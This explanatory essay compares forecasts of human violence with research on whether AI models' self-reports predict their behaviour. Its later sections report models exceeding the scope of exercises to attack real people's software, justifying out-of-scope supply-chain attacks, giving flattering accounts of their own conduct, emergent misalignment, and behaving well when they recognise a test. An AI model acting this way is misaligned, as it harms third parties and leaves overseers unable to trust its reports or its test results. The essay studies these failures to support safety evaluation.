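In 1999 Connecticut passed the first modern law that lets a judge order someone to give up his guns for a limited period even if he has committed no crime. More than 20 states now have such a law. In Connecticut the judge looks first at recent threats and acts of violence, and may then consider older violence, reckless use of guns, drug abuse and earlier confinement in a psychiatric hospital. A judge can therefore order a man with a clean record to give up his guns if he has just threatened to shoot his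 former business partner.

States continue to disagree about extreme risk protection orders. In November 2025, Maine voters approved a law that lets families request them, while Texas passed a law the same year to stop its courts from enforcing them. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the orders are constitutional. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), however, it upheld a similar federal law that disarms people under a domestic violence restraining order if a court has found that they pose a credible threat to someone's safety.

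After Tatiana Tarasoff's murder, the California court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *Risky Business* concludes from the case that trying to have the patient detained may not be enough. California's legislature later limited the duty to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim. This makes the duty much clearer, because therapists can remember whether they heard a threat more easily than they can judge how dangerous someone is. However, the duty may not apply when a patient has attacked three girlfriends but threatens nobody.

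#### What remorse may count for

Courts often reduce sentences for remorse. The US federal sentencing guidelines recommend a lower sentence for a defendant who accepts responsibility, and English judges treat genuine remorse as a mitigating factor. Assessors' impressions of remorse have shown little value in predicting sexual offences, so the practice is hard to justify as a way of predicting future harm. A judge could still think that a remorseful offender deserves less punishment, or value an admission of guilt because it spares the victim a trial.

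Even that defence assumes that courts can recognise remorse. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the state gave a murder defendant heavy doses of an antipsychotic drug during his trial, despite his objection. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that such drugs can change how a defendant looks and reacts, and that jurors in capital cases may choose between life and death based on whether he seems remorseful. Innocent defendants also cannot honestly express remorse for the crime. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court barred judges from using a defendant's silence at sentencing as proof of facts about the offence, but left open whether they may treat it as a sign that he lacks remorse.

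### How accurate these forecasts have been

Courts rarely learn that they have detained a harmless person, because someone in a locked ward has little chance to show that they would have lived peacefully outside. The best-known exception followed *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). Johnnie Baxstrom had finished his prison sentence in New York, but the state kept him in a high-security hospital without the hearing that other patients received. The Supreme Court ruled that this denied him equal protection, and the state had to move or release 966 patients it had confined as too dangerous for ordinary hospitals.

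Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza tracked the patients afterward. *Risky Business* reports that only 20% were reconvicted. Other accounts give 20% as the share who assaulted anyone, in or out of hospital, over four years, which is a broader measure. By either measure, the state had been confining about four people who did not go on to do the predicted harm for each one who did.

These results are good evidence that the state did not need to hold all 966 patients in maximum security, but weaker evidence about what a psychiatrist could have predicted after examining each of them carefully. The hospitals had kept many of the patients for years without making a new forecast for each one. Many were middle-aged by the time they left, and violence is less common at that age. Most also went to other hospitals, where staff could prevent some of the violence.

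Because some death sentences are overturned or commuted, researchers have been able to do similar studies of capital defendants. In *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen (1989) followed Texas prisoners whom juries had judged to be future dangers but who were not executed. They found little difference between these prisoners' later violence and that of murderers whom juries had declined to sentence to death. In *Deadly Speculation* (2004), the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, examined 155 prisoners whom expert witnesses had called dangerous. About 5% later committed a serious assault in prison.

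Many prisoners on death row are so tightly controlled that they have little chance to attack anyone, so the 5% figure is not evidence of what these men would have done elsewhere. The comparison by Marquart and colleagues is more informative because most of the men in both groups lived among other prisoners. It suggests that juries could not distinguish the more dangerous murderers from the rest.

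#### What happens after courts remove guns

Studies of firearm removal bear more directly on how seriously to take threats. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute et al., 2019) describes 21 Californian cases in which people had threatened a mass shooting or behaved as if they were planning one. None of the shootings had happened by the time of the study, but the researchers acknowledged that nobody can tell how many would have happened without the orders. Mass shootings are so rare that these 21 people might well have committed none even if they had kept their guns.

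The evidence on suicide is better. Swanson and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation and Effectiveness of Connecticut's Risk-Based Gun Removal Law*, studied 762 orders and estimated that every 10 to 20 prevented one suicide. They counted suicides after the orders and estimated how many more people would have died if some of those who tried other methods had used a gun. They had no randomly chosen comparison group of people who kept their guns. Most of the orders responded to a risk of suicide, so the estimate is weak evidence about attacks on other people.

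#### Why clinicians overestimate danger

Clinicians and lay people tend to predict too much violence, and *Risky Business* reports that they do so even when researchers tell them the base rate. Part of the reason is that wrongly calling a patient dangerous is less risky for a clinician than wrongly calling him safe. A court or parole board takes responsibility for confining the patient, and the mistake usually stays hidden, whereas a newspaper may report violence by a patient the clinician called safe.

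*Risky Business* describes a hospital that dismissed administrators after a patient escaped, although he hurt no one while out. At another hospital, staff were still distressed and afraid of lawsuits years after a patient they had released killed a relative. The article cites research in which the possibility of litigation led professionals to recommend more secure placements than the predictive evidence justified. It also notes that the manuals for several risk tools tell assessors to give the most weight to whichever source, the file or the patient, reports the most violence.

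The American Psychiatric Association is sympathetic to clinicians who err on the side of predicting danger, because a hospital can correct an unnecessary admission later but cannot undo a killing. That is a sensible reason to detain people at a lower probability of violence, but not to overstate that probability. If clinicians inflate their estimates to be safe and judges then add their own margin, courts will detain more people than either group thinks right.

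### When an accurate predictor is unfair

Two predictors can be equally accurate but not equally acceptable. When Gendreau and colleagues pooled studies of reoffending and weighted the results by sample size, race and adult criminal history had the same correlation with reoffending. Few people who would let a judge consider a defendant's criminal record would also let the judge consider his race.

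In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Duane Buck, whom a Texas jury had sentenced to death for murder. At his trial, a psychologist called by his own lawyers had testified that Buck was unlikely to be violent in future, but also that being black made future violence statistically more likely. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law punishes people for what they do, not for who they are.

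On that principle, a criminal record is fairer evidence than race, sex or age, because the offender chose to commit his crimes and could contest the charges in court. But he has usually served his sentence for them already, and critics argue that lengthening a new sentence because of them punishes him again, this time for something he may never do. He can't prove the forecast wrong while he is locked up, or remove the convictions by behaving well. If the police recorded a larger share of the crimes in his neighbourhood than elsewhere, a sentence based on the forecast will also reflect that inequality.

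Defenders of using defendants' records reply that ignoring an accurate predictor is unfair to the next victim. Judges who aren't allowed to consider a defendant's record also still make forecasts. They may rely instead on how the defendant looks or speaks, which is probably less accurate and certainly harder to challenge on appeal.

A threat has some advantages as a basis for restricting someone. It is usually recent, the speaker chose to make it, and he can withdraw it and give up his gun. Relying on a person's predictions about his own behavior is more troubling, because if patients see that a candid answer like Hendricks's leads to confinement, they will learn to give reassuring ones, and clinicians will lose some of the most useful information they have. A promise of confidentiality would preserve that information, but a court could not then use it to protect anyone.

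Much of the disagreement about particular cases concerns how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *b* be the benefit of restraining someone who would otherwise do serious harm, and *c* the cost of restraining someone who would not. If only these consequences matter, a court should act when the probability of harm, *p*, satisfies

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If taking a harmless man's guns for a year is one-nineteenth as bad as the violence it might prevent, a judge should act at any risk above 5%. If locking him up for a year is one-third as bad, the threshold rises to 25%. The same threat could therefore justify taking his guns but not detaining him.

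The formula gives the same result for any two people whose risks are equal. One man may have a 10% risk because he threatened to kill his former business partner, and another because he is young, unemployed and has an old conviction for assault. Someone who cares only about preventing harm has no reason to treat them differently, but someone who thinks people should be able to avoid restrictions through their own choices will be more willing to restrict the first man, because he could have kept his liberty by not making the threat.

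## Whether an AI model's account of itself predicts its behaviour

Researchers who ask patients to forecast their own violence argue that patients have seen themselves in far more situations than any assessor has. This argument is harder to apply to AI language models, because a model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones and so has no past episodes to recall when someone asks how it behaves under pressure.

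A language model's answers about its own behaviour come from its training. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, including a great deal about real and fictional AI systems. They then train it further on answers that people or other models have approved. When a model is asked whether it would lie to keep a customer happy, the approved answer is no, and the training rewards that answer whether or not the model does lie to customers. Developers don't normally check the model's descriptions of itself against its behaviour at either stage. A model can therefore learn to describe how a good AI assistant behaves without learning how it differs from other assistants.

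A model's descriptions of its own behaviour would still be valuable if they proved accurate, because tests cover only a small share of the situations it meets in use. Long tasks are also expensive to simulate, while asking a question costs almost nothing. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) say in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that anticipating models' tendencies from cheap questionnaires is critical for safe deployment.

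### A direct test of self-forecasts

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' forecasts of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations, including ones for demographic bias, lying under pressure and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

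In each condition, the researchers measured how often the model misbehaved and asked it to predict that rate. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A high correlation means that the model can tell in which conditions it will misbehave more. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each leading model both with and without reasoning before the answer, which made 12 entries.

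The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance of correctly picking which of two conditions has the higher rate, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversion assumes the rates follow bell curves.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with measured rates | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 51% |
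| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 55% |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing its own record in other conditions | 0.19 | 56% |
| A different model's answer, from the same record | 0.28 | 59% |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 58% |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 59% |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.35 | 61% |
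| Other models' measured behaviour in the same conditions | 0.53 | 68% |

The models' forecasts of their own behaviour from a description alone were almost worthless. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give way to objections in a particular subject. It answered 0%, and gave the same answer about a capable AI assistant in general.

Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but the improvement came from recognising which questions were likely to cause trouble for any assistant rather than from self-knowledge. The models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general, and their answers about themselves fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27).

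Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, predicted each model's behaviour from its record better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). The models also made no better use of their own records than of other models' records. In the study of high-risk inpatients, it was unclear whether patients' forecasts were accurate because they had special insight or because they knew their own prior conduct. For these models, the information was in the record, and an outsider could use it at least as well as they could.

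#### Whether there was anything to know

If every model behaved the same way, no model could have special knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that chance variation in the measurements allows. The share was only about 4% for factual questions, because all the models found the same subjects hard. It reached about 97% on tests of whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) breaks the policy it has been given. There was much to learn about each model on those policy tests, but the correlations for direct self-report were 0.01 and 0.08. Showing the models the test material helped only a little, though for these long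 tasks they saw just the opening situation.

Other models' behaviour correlates highly with a model's own, but it can be used for prediction only if someone has already run those models in the same conditions. It also provides a way to test whether self-report improves the prediction (its incremental validity). Once other models' behaviour was taken into account, direct self-report had a correlation of only 0.04 with the remaining variation, and its margin of error included zero. Self-forecasts made with the exact questions added slightly more (0.12). Even this may not be self-knowledge, since a model can notice something in a question that the others missed.

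On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones. The margin of error ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a small improvement is possible.

These results do not show that every denial is false. The analysis would have excluded a model that never misbehaves and says so, because its behaviour would not have varied. The evaluations are also public, and some of the leading models may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

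#### The flattering bias

A forecast can also be too high or too low overall, however well it correlates with the actual results. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap shrank to nine points when they saw the exact questions. The bias was towards the more favourable result, since models also predicted higher scores for themselves than for other agents on factual questions. On a test of misuse under pressure, their predictions for themselves were 42 points below the measured rates.

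(Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with AI agents in general after they had seen the results. But they had predicted in advance that models would understate their harmful behaviour.)

Like a prisoner who expects to stay out of crime, a model that predicts it will behave better than it does could be hiding its harmful tendencies or unaware of them. To test for concealment, the researchers used a list experiment, a survey method in which respondents report how many statements on a list are true without revealing which ones. If models were hiding tendencies they knew about, this method should have revealed more than direct questions did. It didn't, at least where direct questions had failed.

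Some concealment is still possible. The correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when the researchers asked the model which of two situations would lead to more misbehaviour, instead of asking it to state an incriminating rate. On the test of misuse, the models gave constant denials when asked about themselves, but their answers about AI agents in general varied with the situation. They had some information about when assistants misbehave but did not apply it to themselves.

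A model's statement that it would not do something should therefore change a forecast very little, just like a prisoner's promise to a parole board. If a developer can only question the model, asking it what AI agents in general would do will give an answer that is less flattering but as accurate as asking what it would do itself.

#### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to give a model self-knowledge by training it on records of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour.

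This happens because a model's forecasts and its conduct depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a model gives way to objections 40% of the time and is trained to report 40%. If the training also lowers the rate to 25%, the report is accurate only for the model before training. Developers could measure the new rate and train the model again, but that might change the rate again. They would need to reach a point where teaching the model its rate leaves the rate unchanged. Asking people about their intentions can also change what they do, but the effect is usually small.

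The improvement was also narrow, as models that learned to report their rates across whole conditions got no better at predicting their behaviour on exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces a model's response to one prompt already contains that response, so training can connect a report to it, but that no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations.

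#### Watching behaviour in new scenarios

Past behaviour was also a poor predictor when the situations differed, so it was not a reliable substitute for what models say about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar had an AI system write new scenarios from the description of each test, then measured the models' behaviour in them. The correlation with behaviour in the original tests averaged only 0.14, well below what the models achieved by reading the exact questions and guessing.

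The exception was agentic misalignment, a set of scenarios published by Anthropic in 2025 in which a model may resort to blackmail, leak information or cause a death. Behaviour in the new scenarios correlated at 0.56 with behaviour in the originals, the highest of any method on that evaluation. Scenarios of this kind may be easier to imitate. But when the AI system also saw the original scenarios, which should have made its imitations closer, the correlation fell to 0.27. One good result among nine does not show that the method works for serious harms in general.

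### Questionnaires and everyday habits

A model might describe its harmful behaviour inaccurately but its ordinary habits accurately, because there is less incentive to give a flattering answer about habits. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each. It classified each model's behaviour on 23 points, such as whether the model asks the user questions before answering or states its assumptions. It then asked 14 of the models multiple-choice questions about how they typically behave on the same points.

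A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the points, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Rates for individual models ranged from 34.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 69.6% (GPT-5.6 Terra). The models did have stable habits that they could have reported. When Song and colleagues compared a profile based on half of the tasks with profiles based on the other half, the closest match was the same model about 90% of the time.

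Random guessing is a weak comparison, however. If 60% of models share the most common habit, someone who always guesses that habit will be right 60% of the time without asking the models anything. Song and colleagues did not ask the models about AI agents in general, so their results can't show how much of the 50.9% reflects self-knowledge.

Self-reports may also be inaccurate because researchers often use personality questionnaires written for people, and the concepts in them may not fit AI systems. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests. Models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times. Their answers were highly consistent and grouped into five traits.

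Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the ratings was 0.09. People and AI judges largely agreed about which models showed more of each trait (0.51), so unreliable ratings do not explain the low correlation.

People rated guardedness, or how readily a model refuses or hedges, more reliably than any other trait. Models that called themselves more guarded were, if anything, rated slightly less guarded (correlation −0.14). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the only trait for which self-descriptions and ratings had a sizeable correlation (0.40), and with 25 models even that could be chance. Models that described themselves as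 wordy hardly wrote more words than the others.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions more closely to the behaviour. They asked 25 models how far they agreed with statements about the advice they give, such as that they recommend thinking before acting. They then gave the models scenarios, built from the same statements, in which a user had to choose between two courses of action. By the principle of correspondence, the closer match should have made the models' statements better predictors of their advice.

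All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. The comparison used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so the models weren't just recommending what nearly everyone would do. A score below the midpoint does not strictly predict a rate below 50%, so this mismatch alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the self-ratings often failed to show which models were more impulsive than others.

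### Preferences that do not become incentives

Some researchers worry more about a model's goals than its habits. If a model prefers some outcomes to others, it might work harder for the ones it prefers or deliberately do worse on tasks that promote the others. To find such preferences, researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes and fit a ranking to its choices.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the choices of seven models to work out how each ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices that were not used to fit them. The researchers then told the models that they were competing to write the best essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. For each task, a model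 wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low. AI judges compared the entries without knowing the prizes.

The judges preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, since the judges preferred those written after an explicit appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund, and wrote worse entries when winning would support a harmful cause.

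A preference can be real but too weak to change how hard someone works. For example, a woman who would rather give to a cancer charity than to a heart charity may write equally good appeals for both. So this experiment shows that a consistent ranking doesn't establish a motive. Stronger preferences might still affect performance, as the response to harmful causes suggests.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured models' preferences among particular entities and tested whether those preferences influenced later behaviour. They argue that such influence may be a precondition for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in pursuit of a misaligned goal. Earlier researchers had usually told models explicitly how to act, which left it unclear whether the models were following instructions or acting on preferences. According to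 Zhou and Ackerman's summary of the results, the models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

Preferences therefore do predict some behaviour. Recommending a recipient for a donation is a choice between options, much like answering the questions that revealed the preference, whereas writing a better essay is not.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found something similar with economic games. The study used ten established tests and five new ones to measure how much three models valued their own gain, other players' gain, equality and the environment. These estimates did not consistently predict how the models played three games in which these aims conflicted, but estimates based on play in one game helped to predict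 play in the others. The games resembled each other more than they resembled the tests, which again suggests that a forecast works best when it is based on a similar choice.

### Where self-reports did predict behaviour

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found self-reports much more predictive. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 their motivation to do each of a wide range of tasks. In separate sessions, they told the models to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. When a model chose the same task both times it was offered a pair, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. The quality of the work also correlated with ratings given before the task (0.33) and afterwards (0.41).

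These correlations are much higher than the 0.04 for direct self-report in *Strangers to Themselves*, but the models in this study saw the task before rating it. A fairer comparison is with Blandfort and Pawar's models, whose self-forecasts reached 0.43 on factual questions when they had seen the exact test questions. Those models did about as well when they answered for AI agents in general, and the same might be true of motivation ratings. Models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion, and anyone could guess that an assistant would rather explain some code and would do it better.

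Using another AI model to judge the quality of the work may also have affected the results. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness agreed much better with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). But the choice experiment used no judge, so the link between stated motivation and choice is harder to dismiss.

#### Models that researchers made harmful

The strongest evidence that self-reports predict behaviour comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as false trivia or computer code with security flaws. This training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

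In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 in this way, then retrained them on correct versions of the same material. Including the originals, they had 15 variants. They scored each variant's harmfulness by its worst answer in ten attempts at each of 320 provocative prompts. They also asked each variant what it would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, and whether it was harmless or harmful.

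The variants that stated more harmful intentions behaved more harmfully, with a rank correlation of 0.90. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the variants, and 1.0 means identical order.) The correlation for direct self-assessment was 0.79. The variants answered without being shown examples of their own behaviour. On this evidence, asking a model about its intentions can reveal that its training has gone badly wrong.

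The averages are less reassuring about models that developers have tried to repair. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Variants of GPT-4.1 | Measured harmfulness | Stated harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| Trained on false trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Retrained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
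| Retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After the models were retrained on correct trivia, their stated intentions were almost back to normal, but they were still six times as harmful as the original models. They were slightly more harmful than the models trained on insecure code but described themselves as much less harmful. A developer who used self-reports to choose between the two would have picked the more harmful one. The gap between self-reports and behaviour was mainly in the two smaller sizes of GPT-4.1, as the full-sized model recovered better.

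#### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

In April 2026 one of the same researchers, working with a different team, reported a more serious failure. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of the model Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad material. They showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

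The versions trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in at least 96% of trials. They also gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 87% to 93% of the test questions. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the well-behaved system every time, although they gave harmful answers on 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The security and legal advice versions were therefore about as harmful as the versions that had described themselves as misaligned.

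Weckauff and colleagues also showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The version trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The version trained on insecure code did so only 14% of the time, but it picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

Self-reports were partly informative even for the three versions that described themselves as well behaved. On a finer scale of self-assessed misalignment, these versions scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A developer who asked several kinds of question and compared the answers with the original model's would have noticed that something had changed.

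Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training on malicious advice may lead a model to write as a malicious character would, both giving harmful advice and describing itself as harmful. The self-description would then be accurate even if the model had no information about its own conduct, because the advice and the description would come from the same character. If some kinds of training changed the conduct but not the self-description, the two would no longer match, as happened in half of these versions.

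Two further results fit this explanation. In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, the patterns linked to harmful behaviour were nearly independent of those linked to self-assessment. And models trained to claim consciousness before being trained on bad advice rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but behaved no more harmfully.

### Ranking models and predicting situations

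The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Vaugrante and colleagues asked whether self-reports can rank models by how harmful they are overall, while Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model can predict in which situations it will misbehave more.

A model's statements about itself can be good evidence of how often it misbehaves compared with other models, but useless for predicting which situations it will misbehave in. Suppose three versions of a model misbehave in 5%, 30% and 70% of tests, and predict rates of 1%, 10% and 40% for themselves in every situation. These predictions rank the versions correctly. But if each version misbehaves mainly when someone threatens to shut it down, the predictions won't show that. *Strangers to Themselves* would score each version zero, because each predicts the same rate for every situation.

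This distinction does not explain everything, because Contreras and Taubenfeld and colleagues also used self-reports to rank models, and the rankings were poor. They compared ordinary models, which developers had trained towards much the same ideal of a helpful and careful assistant. Vaugrante and colleagues' variants ranged from almost harmless to flagrantly harmful, and any predictor looks better when the differences are that large. Self-reports may therefore identify a flagrantly harmful model but not the more cautious of two commercial assistants.

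A developer about to release a model usually wants to know when it will misbehave, and direct self-reports are weakest at predicting this. They may be more useful for detecting that training has damaged a model, but even then a model's admission that it is misaligned is more informative than its denial. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 newly trained versions are broadly harmful. Half of the harmful versions choose the description of a misaligned system, as three of Weckauff and colleagues' six did, and 2% of the harmless ones choose it by mistake. Of the 44 versions that choose it, 25 (57%) are harmful, so the developer should investigate all 44. Of the 956 that describe themselves as well behaved, 25 (2.6%) are harmful, compared with 5% of all versions, so the developer would still have to test them.

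## What an AI model's past actions show about its future ones

A developer can ask a model about itself and watch what it does at the same point in the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did both after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was working on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access when it used deception to try to attack the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It called the people it was targeting "personas".

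### What the models said and what they did next

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode from just before one of the harmful steps. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took such a summary, corrected the passages that described real people as simulated, and added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer had a long-standing account and that the plan would affect real people. In some runs the model carried on with the task, while another AI system invented the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs the researchers asked it questions instead, including whether attacking would harm a real person.

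With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in all but 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in circumstances where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. These were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never continued. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

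The answers and the actions came from separate runs, so the models did not announce that they would harm someone and then do it. A question about harm makes a model consider harm, but the task may not. Of the runs in which a model kept attacking, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, included reasoning that mentioned harm to real people or systems. Some of the gap between answers and actions may therefore exist because the models did not consider harm. Either way, a forecaster could not infer from a model's correct answer about harm that it would stop.

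Anthropic found something similar in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during misconfigured exercises. In one incident, Mythos 5 chose a harmful plan while describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic replayed that decision with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

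Weakening the model's belief that the target was simulated did not make it stop more often, so this stated belief was probably not the main cause of its conduct, at least while it had any doubt that the target was real. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did make the model abandon its original route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

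Both experiments began partway through a task, with the model's earlier steps in the text it was continuing. Anthropic tested how much those steps mattered by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. The model's most recent actions predicted its next ones well, and within a few steps they could outweigh an explicit instruction.

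### A hundred scenarios and the reasons for stopping

One episode can't show how common this conduct is, so Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, two to five times each. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and the model could apparently reach parties outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of delivering harmful code to an outside party, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

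| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm, or outside the task's scope |
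| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same record, but their different reasons for holding back justify different forecasts. Suppose two men each decide not to attack a former business partner, one because the partner is out of town and the other because he cannot bring himself to hurt him. Once the partner returns, only the second man still has his reason for holding back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might act if it had better tools, an easier target or more skill. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or scope, and those reasons would still apply.

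The trend across models is consistent with this. Rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, as the models became more capable and presumably were stopped by fewer obstacles. But these models also differ in training, so a better test would run GPT-5.5 through the same scenarios with the obstacles removed.

A stated reason is also a self-report, and Järviniemi and colleagues call their classification of the reasons indicative because many runs contained a mixture. GPT-6 Astra shows the risk of relying too much on stated reasons. It usually cited harm or scope when it held back, yet it attempted the final step in nearly a third of runs. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that the model sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope. Its justifications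 included claims that nobody had explicitly forbidden the attack and that no other route was left.

Even a score of zero does not rule out future attempts. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but a model with a true rate of 1% would produce that result about one time in 20. A developer whose model carries out millions of tasks would want much stronger evidence.

### When good conduct works like a reassurance

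A model's good conduct during a test is weak evidence of how it will act later if the model can recognise that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new model versions would do serious harm in use. A test catches 80 of them if none of them recognise it, and no harmless version fails. Of the 920 versions that pass, 20 are harmful, so passing lowers a version's estimated risk from 10% to about 2%. If three-quarters of the harmful versions recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 20. Then 80 of the 980 versions that pass are harmful, so passing lowers the estimated risk only to about 8%. Failing is an equally strong sign of harm in both cases.

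Many models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of AI systems being tested and 333 of AI systems in real use. They asked the models questions such as whether the interaction seemed to have emerged naturally. The models' AUCs for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

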